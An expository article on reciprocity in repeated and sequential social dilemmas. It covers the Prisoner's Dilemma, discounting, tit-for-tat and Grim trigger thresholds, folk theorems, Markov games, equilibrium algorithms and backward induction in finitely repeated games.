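# Cooperation Through Self-Interested Reciprocity in Repeated and Sequential Social Dilemmas

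## Social dilemmas, selfish objectives and conditional strategies

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Rival firms setting prices and hostile states setting military budgets are standard examples. Each has a reason to undercut or out-arm the other, but both end up poorer when both do it. Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on how the partner has behaved. It may sustain cooperation without goodwill, because a player who cares only about its own payoff may still do better by cooperating if defecting today means losing the partner's cooperation tomorrow. Economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied when this reasoning holds, and most have started from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

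### The one-shot game

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. Staying silent is cooperation, and testifying is defection. In the game itself, two players, Ann and Bob, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect and receive the payoffs below (Ann's first).

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
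|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is better for her in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

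Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). The argument for defection uses only the ranking T > R > P > S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the players need not know each other's payoffs, since each player's own payoffs are enough to make defection the better choice. Researchers who study the repeated game usually add a second condition, that R is at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate steadily.

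The dilemma remains even when one player sees the other's move before choosing. The philosopher David Hume, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help. But under the payoffs above, the farmer who has already had help gets 5 for staying at home and 3 for returning the favour. That farmer is able to reciprocate but has no later harvest to lose by refusing. The neighbour foresees the refusal and expects 0 for helping and 1 for not helping, so both harvest alone.

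### Repetition and the discount factor

Now let Ann and Bob play again and again, each remembering every earlier round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. A payoff in the next round counts for δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away for δ² times, and so on. A player who gets x in every round therefore values the whole game at

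x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 and endless mutual defection 10.

δ can measure either a player's patience or the probability that another round takes place. Under the second interpretation, players care equally about every round, but their relationship may end after any of them, so a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. The calculations are the same under both interpretations. If players are impatient and the game may also end, the two numbers are multiplied, so a player who discounts by 0.95 in a game that continues with probability 0.95 should choose as if δ were about 0.9. As δ approaches 0, the repeated game approaches the one-shot game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers have used this to explain why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities and tip better in restaurants close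 to home.

### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A Grim trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. Against a partner who defects only in round 2, both players cooperate in rounds 1 and 2 and defect in round 3. The tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation in round 4, while the Grim trigger player keeps defecting.

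| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |

A best response to a partner's strategy is a strategy that earns at least as much against it as any other would. If Bob defects in every round whatever Ann does, her best response is to defect too, which earns her 1 a round instead of 0. If Bob plays Grim trigger and δ is 0.9, Ann earns 30 by cooperating throughout. Defecting from the start would earn her 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Cooperation is therefore her best response on purely selfish grounds. At δ = 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25, so she should defect.

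A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If both players always defect, their strategies form an equilibrium in both the one-shot and repeated games. At δ = 0.9, two Grim trigger strategies also form an equilibrium in the repeated game, and the players cooperate in every round.

Two tit-for-tat players also form a Nash equilibrium if the future matters enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) remarks in passing that they do not, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But a second tit-for-tat player also cooperates in every round, so it earns the same as a player who always cooperates. At δ = 0.9, both earn 30 against tit-for-tat, while alternating between defection and cooperation earns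 about 26 and steady defection earns 14. A tie is enough for a Nash equilibrium, including under the paper's own definition.

Tit-for-tat fails the stricter test of subgame perfection, a concept due to the economist Reinhard Selten. A set of strategies passes if it remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, which makes its threats credible. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects once by accident. Bob then retaliates, Ann answers the retaliation, and they go on alternating. For Bob this sequence of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on is worth about 26. If he let the slip pass, both would return to cooperation at once and he would have 30, so he has no selfish reason to retaliate. Grim trigger passes the test, provided that a player's own defection sets it off as well as the partner's. After a slip, neither player gains by cooperating with someone who will always defect, so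 the threat is credible. The drawback is that a single accident ends cooperation permanently.

### Objectives and strategies

An agent with a selfish objective aims only to maximize its own payoff, but the best strategy for doing so can differ from one partner to another. Ann has the same objective throughout the examples above, yet she should defect against a partner who never reacts and cooperate with a Grim trigger player when δ is 0.9.

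Conversely, agents with different objectives can make identical moves. Suppose Carol values her partner's payoff exactly as much as her own. She values the outcome at 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so she cooperates even in the one-shot game, whatever her partner chooses. Someone who watched Ann and Carol each play thirty rounds with a Grim trigger player could not tell them apart. Their moves would differ only if circumstances changed, for example if the partner stopped reacting to defection or the players learned that the next round was the last. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence of altruism, and defection in a single encounter is weak evidence that an agent would defect in a long relationship.

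"Selfish" here means only that an agent pursues its own payoff, which can stand for whatever the agent wants. Two charities, for example, are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would have more to spend on its cause by advertising against the other, whatever the other does, but both would have more if neither advertised.

### Dilemmas without a labelled move

In the Prisoner's Dilemma one of the two moves is labelled "cooperate", but most real dilemmas have no such label. Suppose two fishers share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave in autumn grows by a quarter before spring, up to that limit. Together they do best by leaving 80 tonnes each year and splitting the rest, which from a full lake gives them 10 tonnes each. If one of them takes 26 tonnes one year while the other keeps to 10, they leave 64 tonnes. These grow to 80 by spring, so under the 80-tonne rule neither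 can fish the next year. Over the two years the first fisher lands 26 tonnes and the second 10, whereas each would have landed 20 if both had kept to 10 tonnes a year.

Whether a day's catch counts as defection in this game depends on how many fish are in the lake. Ten tonnes each is restraint when the lake is full but overfishing when it holds only 80 tonnes. Cooperating is therefore a course of action over many seasons rather than a fixed daily catch.

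A Markov game is the standard model for such situations. It has a set of states (here the fish stock), a set of actions for each player (how much to catch), a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions, and a reward for each player. A policy maps each state to a probability for each action. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' rewards. They call a Markov game a social dilemma when no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, so that a partner can exploit anyone who commits to always cooperating. Other researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas. Maximising the sum is a natural standard when the players are in symmetric positions. It is less helpful when they could divide the gains in several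 ways, because they also have to agree on a division.

Reciprocity in a Markov game also requires the state to include some record of past actions. If a lake holds 80 tonnes of fish in spring, a fisher who remembers no past catches can tell that somebody overfished, but not who. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that without such a record, players cannot maintain cooperation in either of the two games they studied.

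### From RAND to learning agents

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with these payoff rankings a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle on unconditional defection. John Nash commented on a draft of the report, and Flood printed ten sentences of his comments in a footnote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length, treated a chance of ending and an interest rate on payoffs as equivalent, and described what is now called Grim trigger as an equilibrium of the indefinite game. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in the same period, calling them stochastic games.

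Biologists came to reciprocity through a different question, how natural selection could favour help that reduces the helper's own fitness. Robert Trivers, in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), presented a model in which selection can work against cheaters who do not reciprocate, and applied it to cleaning symbioses, the warning cries of birds and human exchange. Animals in such a model can reciprocate because selection favours it, without reasoning as Ann and Bob do.

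The political scientist Robert Axelrod brought the two lines together. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) asked when cooperation will emerge among egoists without a central authority, and modelled the problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that members of a population play in pairs. He also ran the computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous, and wrote with the biologist William Hamilton on the implications for evolution. In the preface to his 1984 book, he asks, among other questions, when a strategy established in a group can resist invasion by a less cooperative one.

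Researchers in multi-agent learning, who study how several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, then took up the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich cite, among other work, a 1996 paper by Sandholm and Crites and a 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues that used deep neural networks. They describe their own project as a variant of Axelrod's question, with artificial agents in place of people.

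### Three separate questions

These groups of researchers asked different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Game theorists have mostly asked whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. Their main positive results, the folk theorems, show that many exist when players care enough about the future. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Swistak, 2025) finds only inefficient equilibria when both players know how long the game will last or discount the future heavily. Existence proofs do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of the discount factor δ, and neither player can escape it alone.

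Someone choosing or designing a single agent has to judge whether reciprocity is a good policy against an unknown partner, who may not be playing an equilibrium strategy. If δ is 0.9 and the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a Grim trigger player, an agent that always defects earns 50 from the cooperator and 14 from the Grim trigger player, while a tit-for-tat agent earns 30 from each. Tit-for-tat is the better choice only if the chance of meeting Grim trigger is above five in nine. No strategy is best against every partner, so any recommendation depends on a guess about who the partners will be. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, similarly treats conditional strategies as designs for agents that should do well against a variety of likely opponents, including copies of themselves.

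Selfish learners may not find reciprocity by themselves, even when a cooperative equilibrium exists and tit-for-tat may be an excellent strategy to program into an agent. These learners begin with no strategy and adjust towards whatever raises their own payoff. A learner that tries cooperating with a partner who always defects gets 0 instead of 1 and learns to stop. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that mutual defection can be a more robust end point for learning than cooperation even in the simplest case, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember one round. They therefore build reciprocity into their agent instead of relying on selfish training to produce it.

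## What the folk theorem proves when every move is seen

Grim trigger sustains cooperation between Ann and Bob at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.2. The threshold between these values comes from comparing a player's total discounted payoff from cooperating with that from defecting. These results depend on both players seeing every past move correctly and neither knowing of a last round.

### The threshold for Grim trigger

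Suppose Bob plays Grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. If Ann keeps cooperating, she gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If she defects, she gets T now and at most P in each later round, because Bob will defect from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Ann gains 2 once by defecting and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, those later losses, once discounted, add up to 2.

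This makes mutual Grim trigger a Nash equilibrium. To test for subgame perfection, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* uses the single-deviation principle, under which strategies are subgame perfect if, after every possible history, no player gains by changing one move and then returning to the strategy. If Grim trigger is defined so that a player's own defection also sets it off, the threat to defect forever is credible at any δ. The only other condition is the inequality above, so the pair is subgame perfect when δ ≥ 1/2.

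No other strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round at a lower δ than Grim trigger. Ann can always secure 1 a round by defecting, so permanent defection is the harshest punishment Bob can impose, and Grim trigger already uses it. Less patient players may still do better than mutual defection by taking turns. Suppose Ann defects while Bob cooperates in odd rounds, they swap roles in even rounds, and both defect forever if either departs from the schedule. A player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth 5δ/(1 − δ²), against 1/(1 − δ) for defecting at once. Turn-taking is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4. This result depends on the payoffs, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which permanent defection is the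 only equilibrium below δ = 1/2.

### Tit-for-tat needs more patience

A tit-for-tat partner returns to cooperation as soon as Ann does, which gives her another way to cheat. She can defect once, cooperate in the next round while Bob retaliates, and then find him cooperating again. Over those two rounds she gets T + δS instead of R + δR. The detour does not pay when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. If it pays once it pays every time, so below 2/3 Ann would alternate between defecting and cooperating. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 to her, steady defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. Longer spells of defection are less tempting. Defecting twice before returning stops paying at a δ of about 0.55, and defecting forever stops paying at 1/2. Mutual tit-for-tat is thus a Nash equilibrium from δ = 2/3.

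*Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes from Northwestern University, works through the same deviations with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. All the thresholds then equal 1/2, so the example doesn't show how the two strategies differ.

When δ is at least 2/3, always cooperating and tit-for-tat are equally good best replies to tit-for-tat. This tie does not undo the tit-for-tat equilibrium, contrary to Lerer and Peysakhovich's remark. Two unconditional cooperators are not in equilibrium, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes, because either would gain by defecting. In the tit-for-tat equilibrium, however, a player loses nothing by giving up the willingness to retaliate as long as nobody defects, so self-interest does not keep the threat in place.

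Mutual tit-for-tat still fails subgame perfection, and the single-deviation principle shows the values of δ at which each move tit-for-tat prescribes fails. The table applies the principle to the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each row compares the prescribed move with the alternative, assuming both players follow tit-for-tat afterwards.

| Own last move, partner's last move | Prescribed move | Value of prescribed move | Value of the alternative | Prescribed move is optimal when |
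|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | 3/(1 − δ) | 5/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| C, D | D | 5/(1 − δ²) | 3/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| D, C | C | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | 1/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| D, D | D | 1/(1 − δ) | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

Players will cooperate in the first place only if their δ is at least 2/3, but with any δ above 2/3 they would rather not retaliate against a single defection. After mutual defection, a player with a δ above 1/4 would rather cooperate once, which leads the two players to take turns defecting, than keep defecting. No value of δ satisfies all four rows.

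Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the exact conditions under which mutual tit-for-tat is subgame perfect. The discount factor must equal a specific value determined by the payoffs, and the payoffs must satisfy T + S = R + P, which fails here because 5 + 0 is not 3 + 1. The Northwestern payoffs satisfy this equation, but tit-for-tat is then subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2.

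Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result about reactive strategies, which depend on the partner's past moves but not on one's own. Suppose neither player randomizes, Bob's strategy is reactive, and the pair of strategies stays subgame perfect over a range of values of Ann's discount factor. Then both players must always defect. Bob's future behaviour depends only on Ann's past moves, so two histories that differ only in Bob's moves must leave Ann with equally good prospects. If they are equally good at many discount factors, her payoffs must match round by round, and since each of the four outcomes gives her a different payoff, the play itself must match. Bob's moves then have no effect on later play, so he should defect in every round. Unless it relies on particular values of the discount factor, credible reciprocity without randomizing therefore requires players to respond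 to their own past moves as well as their partner's.

### What the theorem states

Threats can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, which is why they call the result the folk theorem. Its precise statement uses average payoffs. A player's average payoff is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a constant payoff of 3 a round averages 3.

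A pair of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the one-shot game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the one-shot pairs are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Players can reach the other feasible pairs by rotating among the outcomes, or by following a coin toss that both can see.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, if the player knows what they are doing and makes the best reply. For player i it is

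min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff).

If Bob cooperates, Ann's best reply earns her 5, and if he defects, it earns her 1. Her minmax payoff is therefore 1. A payoff pair is individually rational if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in an infinitely repeated game with two players, sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoff pair that gives each of them strictly more than their minmax payoff. For each such pair, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs. The threshold depends on the pair.

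Every equilibrium payoff must lie in the feasible and individually rational set. A player who expected less than the minmax payoff could do better by playing a best reply in each round. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call this direction obvious and the converse surprising. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the set is a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (4⅓, 1) and (1, 4⅓).

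### Making punishers willing to punish

The proof is short if the strategies only need to form a Nash equilibrium. The players follow a plan, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. A deviator gains for one round and loses in all later ones, so a patient player does not deviate. But punishing may hurt the punishers, and then the threat is not credible.

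James Friedman's 1971 solution was to punish by returning permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Nobody can gain by deviating alone from this punishment, so everyone is willing to carry it out. This lets patient players sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than the one-shot equilibrium. Grim trigger is the simplest example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is both the one-shot equilibrium and the harshest punishment, so Friedman's theorem already covers all the payoffs that the folk theorem does in that game.

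In other games, players can push each other's payoffs below those of every one-shot equilibrium. One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples can model two players who may attack each other. Both get 1 if neither attacks and −1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets −2 and the victim 0. In the one-shot game, each player does better by not attacking, whatever the other does, so both get 1 in equilibrium. But the minmax payoff is 0, so the folk theorem also covers wasteful outcomes such as an average of 0.5 each, which the players could reach by both attacking in a quarter of the rounds, chosen by coin tosses.

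Nobody would aim for this outcome, but it shows the difficulty clearly. When the coins call for an attack, Ann gains 1 by holding back. To punish her alone, Bob would have to attack while she holds back, and he would lose 2 a round. He would do so only to avoid a heavier punishment, and someone would have to be willing to carry that out too. Players who do not discount future payoffs can make each punishment longer than the last. With discounting, the distant rounds of a long punishment hardly count, and Fudenberg and Maskin show that such a chain of threats must break down in this game.

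They avoid the chain by having both players punish each other at the same time. After any deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. In the attack game, one round of mutual attack is enough when δ is at least 2/3. If Ann holds back when she should attack, she gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of an expected 0.5 in the next round. That is a loss of 1.5, so she follows the plan if 1.5δ is at least 1. The same comparison applies during the punishment, because holding back then brings on another round of it. Players go through with the punishment because that is the quickest way back to the plan.

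In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this method gives a milder alternative to Grim trigger, in which both players defect for a few rounds after any defection and then cooperate again. One round of punishment is never enough to deter defection when δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least about 0.618, and three when it is at least about 0.544. The Northwestern notes give the same thresholds because their payoffs have the same ratio of gain to loss. At δ = 0.9, each player's total discounted payoff from the start of a two-round punishment is 26.2, compared with 10 under Grim trigger.

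Three or more players may be unable to hold one another to their minmax payoffs all at once. In that case, Fudenberg and Maskin have the group punish the deviator, then reward the punishers with slightly higher payoffs than they would otherwise have received. This works if the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward some without rewarding the deviator. In their counterexample, three players each get 1 if all choose the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. Their payoffs are always identical, so no such reward is possible. The minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, however patient they are.

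At a fixed δ, subgame perfection may exclude payoffs that Nash equilibrium allows. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which the two sets of payoffs are the same for every δ above a calculable level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are the same at every δ, because the harshest punishment is itself an equilibrium.

### Games in which the state changes

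In a Markov game, a deviation can change the game that follows. For example, a fisher who takes too much leaves fewer fish for everyone. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) proved that the folk theorem extends to a wide range of Markov games, even though players have many more ways to deviate.

The main condition is that no single player can make a change irreversible. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) require that, whatever one player does, the others can keep every state within reach. Today's state then has little effect on the distant future, so very patient players face nearly the same feasible and minmax payoffs wherever they start, as in an ordinary repeated game. Without the condition, this resemblance to a repeated game can disappear completely. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out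 that any one-shot game can be treated as the first round of a Markov game with two states, the second of which the players can never leave. If a Prisoner's Dilemma leads straight to such a state and nothing more happens there, the players have no chance to reciprocate.

The lake with two fishers violates the condition, because either fisher can empty it for good. Cooperation may still be an equilibrium, but showing this requires a separate calculation. Suppose that after any overfishing both fishers try to net everything left, and share it equally. Starting from a full lake, the most profitable deviation is to take 90 tonnes while the other takes 10, which leaves no fish and so no way for the partner to retaliate. Restraint is worth 10/(1 − δ) tonnes, which is at least 90 only if δ is at least 8/9.

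Dutta's result also applies in the limit where players become very patient while the game changes at a fixed pace. According to *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes*, the discounted time needed to move between states then shrinks to zero. This limit is a poor approximation for fishers who plan ten years ahead on a lake that takes thirty years to recover.

### Computing an equilibrium

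The proofs are constructive enough to turn into algorithms. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives one for two-player repeated games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game, whereas nobody knew of a comparably fast method for one-shot games. The repeated problem is easier because players can threaten to punish each other. Andersen and Conitzer summarise the method as computing each player's minmax punishment and then looking for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more. They add that even the minmax step can take too much computation in very large games.

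*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the approach to games in which each round is itself a Markov game. The algorithm first solves two zero-sum games to find the payoff each player can guarantee alone. It then looks for the egalitarian point, where the player who gains less over their guaranteed payoff gains as much as possible. To find this point, it treats the players as a single decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusts the weights by a kind of binary search. Finally, it adds threats that make deviation unprofitable.

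One of their tests was a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid. Each of two agents could head for a shared goal in the centre or walk one step further to a private goal at the side. Heading for the centre was better for each agent whatever the other did. When both headed there, each had an even chance of arriving first, and they averaged 46.5 points. The algorithm found an equilibrium worth 88.8 to each. In it, one agent waited beside the central goal until the other had reached its private goal, so that both scored together, and they swapped roles in alternate rounds. The researchers had expected both agents to walk to the sides.

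These results cover an easier case than Dutta's theorem does. The grid returns to its starting position after every round, so no damage carries over, and agents who care only about long-run averages are in effect perfectly patient. The results also require both agents to follow the strategies the algorithm computes, but an agent that computes its half of an equilibrium has no guarantee that an independent partner will play the other half.

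### Too many equilibria

Permanent defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem like Friedman's for four remedies for social dilemmas (repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts), and note that universal, unconditional defection remains an equilibrium under each.

Equilibria can also be very unequal. Suppose Ann defects in three of every five rounds and cooperates in the other two, while Bob cooperates in all five. Ann averages 4.2 and Bob 1.2. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. If δ is at least about 0.95, neither gains by departing, because mutual defection gives Bob only 1 a round. Selfish reciprocity can therefore enforce exploitation as well as fair exchange, provided that the victim does slightly better than under mutual defection.

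Rasmusen (1992) adds that subgame perfection places virtually no restriction on how players behave over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. If Ann and Bob defect for ten rounds and then start to cooperate, they could have been following an equilibrium plan all along, provided they are patient enough. A record of behaviour can therefore hardly refute the theory without further assumptions about which equilibrium people will play.

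The folk theorem contains no rule for choosing among these equilibria. The egalitarian point is one candidate, and Munoz de Cote and Littman mention another, the pair that maximises the product of the players' gains. Even if only Grim trigger and permanent defection are possible, Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. At δ = 0.6, Grim trigger is the better choice only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to play it too. At δ = 0.9, a probability of 1 in 17 is enough, because she loses 1 if her attempt at cooperation fails and gains 16 if it succeeds. More patience makes cooperation possible and also less risky, but it never removes the defecting equilibrium. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium people reach.

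### Renegotiation

Subgame perfection requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Suppose Ann defects against Bob, who plays Grim trigger, at δ = 0.9. Each now expects 1 a round, for a discounted total of 10, but could have 30 if they started again. If they can talk, Bob has as much reason as Ann to call off the punishment. But if Ann foresees this, the threat no longer deters her. The same problem affects any punishment that leaves both players worse off than a fresh start, including mutual minmax punishment. This is awkward for the theory because it assumes the players could coordinate on a good equilibrium at the outset, and the same ability would let them do so again after a defection.

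Players can avoid the problem if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose a lone defector must make amends by cooperating in the next round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. If the offender refuses, the same requirement applies in the next round. Defecting and then making amends gives Ann 5 + 0δ over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ, so the scheme deters her if δ is at least 2/3. Once she has defected, she does better by making amends than by refusing if δ is at least 1/3. Bob gets 5 in the round of amends, so he doesn't want to waive it. At δ = 0.9, he expects 32 from that round onward and Ann expects 27, and no feasible agreement could raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's. Unlike tit-for-tat players, both must keep track of who defected without provocation, which is easy only when both see every move.

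## Theory for short games and known endings

Suppose Ann and Bob know that they will play exactly ten rounds and count every round equally. No rounds follow round 10, so they play it as a one-shot dilemma and both defect. In round 9, neither player's move can change what happens in round 10, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Defecting in every round is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it gives each player 10 points instead of the 30 they would get if both always cooperated. The same argument applies to a game of a million rounds.

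Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium, even one that is not subgame perfect. The strategies may still prescribe cooperation, but only after histories that never occur. If players did sometimes cooperate in equilibrium, there would be a last round in which one of them might do so. That player could gain by defecting in that round instead and would lose nothing later, because the partner was already going to defect in all the remaining rounds.

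### What backward induction assumes

Ann will defect in round 10 simply because she is rational. To be sure of defecting in round 9, she must also believe that Bob will be rational in round 10, since otherwise he might reward her for cooperating. In round 8 she must believe that Bob believes the same of her, and by round 1 the chain is nine beliefs deep. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They also assume common knowledge of the payoffs and the number of rounds. But according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

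Critics have asked whether common knowledge of rationality is coherent here. Much of the debate concerns the centipede game, in which two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack until someone takes two or the stack runs out. By backward induction, the first player takes two bills immediately, although with a tall stack both would earn more by taking one at a time. Critics object that if the first player takes only one, the second has evidence that the first is not rational in the assumed sense, and so has no basis for predicting the next move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Under that assumption, Ann must expect Bob to defect in the next round even after a long run in which neither has defected.

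*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome when players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) answers the objection for that game using only the weaker assumption that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. The player who moves just before the last point that play could reach knows that the other will stop there, and would do better to stop first. The last point must therefore be the first move, and nobody has to reason about how a surprised player would react. Aumann adds that the weaker assumption is not enough in every game. "Knowledge" here also means absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1, and few real players could be that certain of each other.

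### Doubt about the partner

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. She compares defecting in every round with cooperating until Bob defects or the last round arrives, and defecting from then on. Her total payoffs over n rounds are as follows.

| Ann's plan | Bob plays tit-for-tat | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round, but stop if Bob defects | 3(n − 1) + 5 | n − 1 |
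| Always defect | 5 + (n − 1) | n |

Cooperating earns 2(n − 1) more against tit-for-tat and 1 less against a constant defector. It is the better plan when 2(n − 1)p > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(2n − 1).

For two rounds, p must exceed 1/3, but for ten rounds it only has to exceed about 5%. Ann risks one point however long the game is, while her possible gain grows with each additional round.

This one-sided calculation illustrates the idea, but it is not the full equilibrium, because it assumes that Bob follows a fixed habit if he is not a tit-for-tat player. A selfish Bob who foresaw Ann's plan would do better to imitate a tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues analysed this case with a model in which Ann believes there is a small probability that Bob can play only tit-for-tat, and otherwise he is as selfish and rational as she is. They use sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy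 to be optimal from every point onward, given beliefs that the player updates in line with the other's strategy.

If Bob departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that he is selfish, and backward induction leads them to defect in all remaining rounds. He can therefore exploit Ann for at most one round by defecting unprovoked. Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect herself, which guarantees her a payoff that grows with p and the number of rounds left. Bob can earn nearly as much as she does by continuing to play tit-for-tat, so he does this when enough rounds remain. With the standard payoffs and p = 0.1, the bound in the proof implies that a selfish Bob plays tit-for-tat with certainty while more than 62 rounds remain.

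The main theorem is that, in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. In a long enough game, both players must therefore cooperate in most rounds. The numerical bounds are loose. For one set of payoffs, they would allow defection in the last ten rounds even if Ann were certain that Bob played tit-for-tat, although she should then defect only in the last one.

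Ann does not have to actually doubt that Bob is selfish. If she knows he is selfish but he is not sure that she knows, he still imitates tit-for-tat and she pretends to be deceived. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing happens with doubts several levels further removed, about what each player knows of the other's knowledge.

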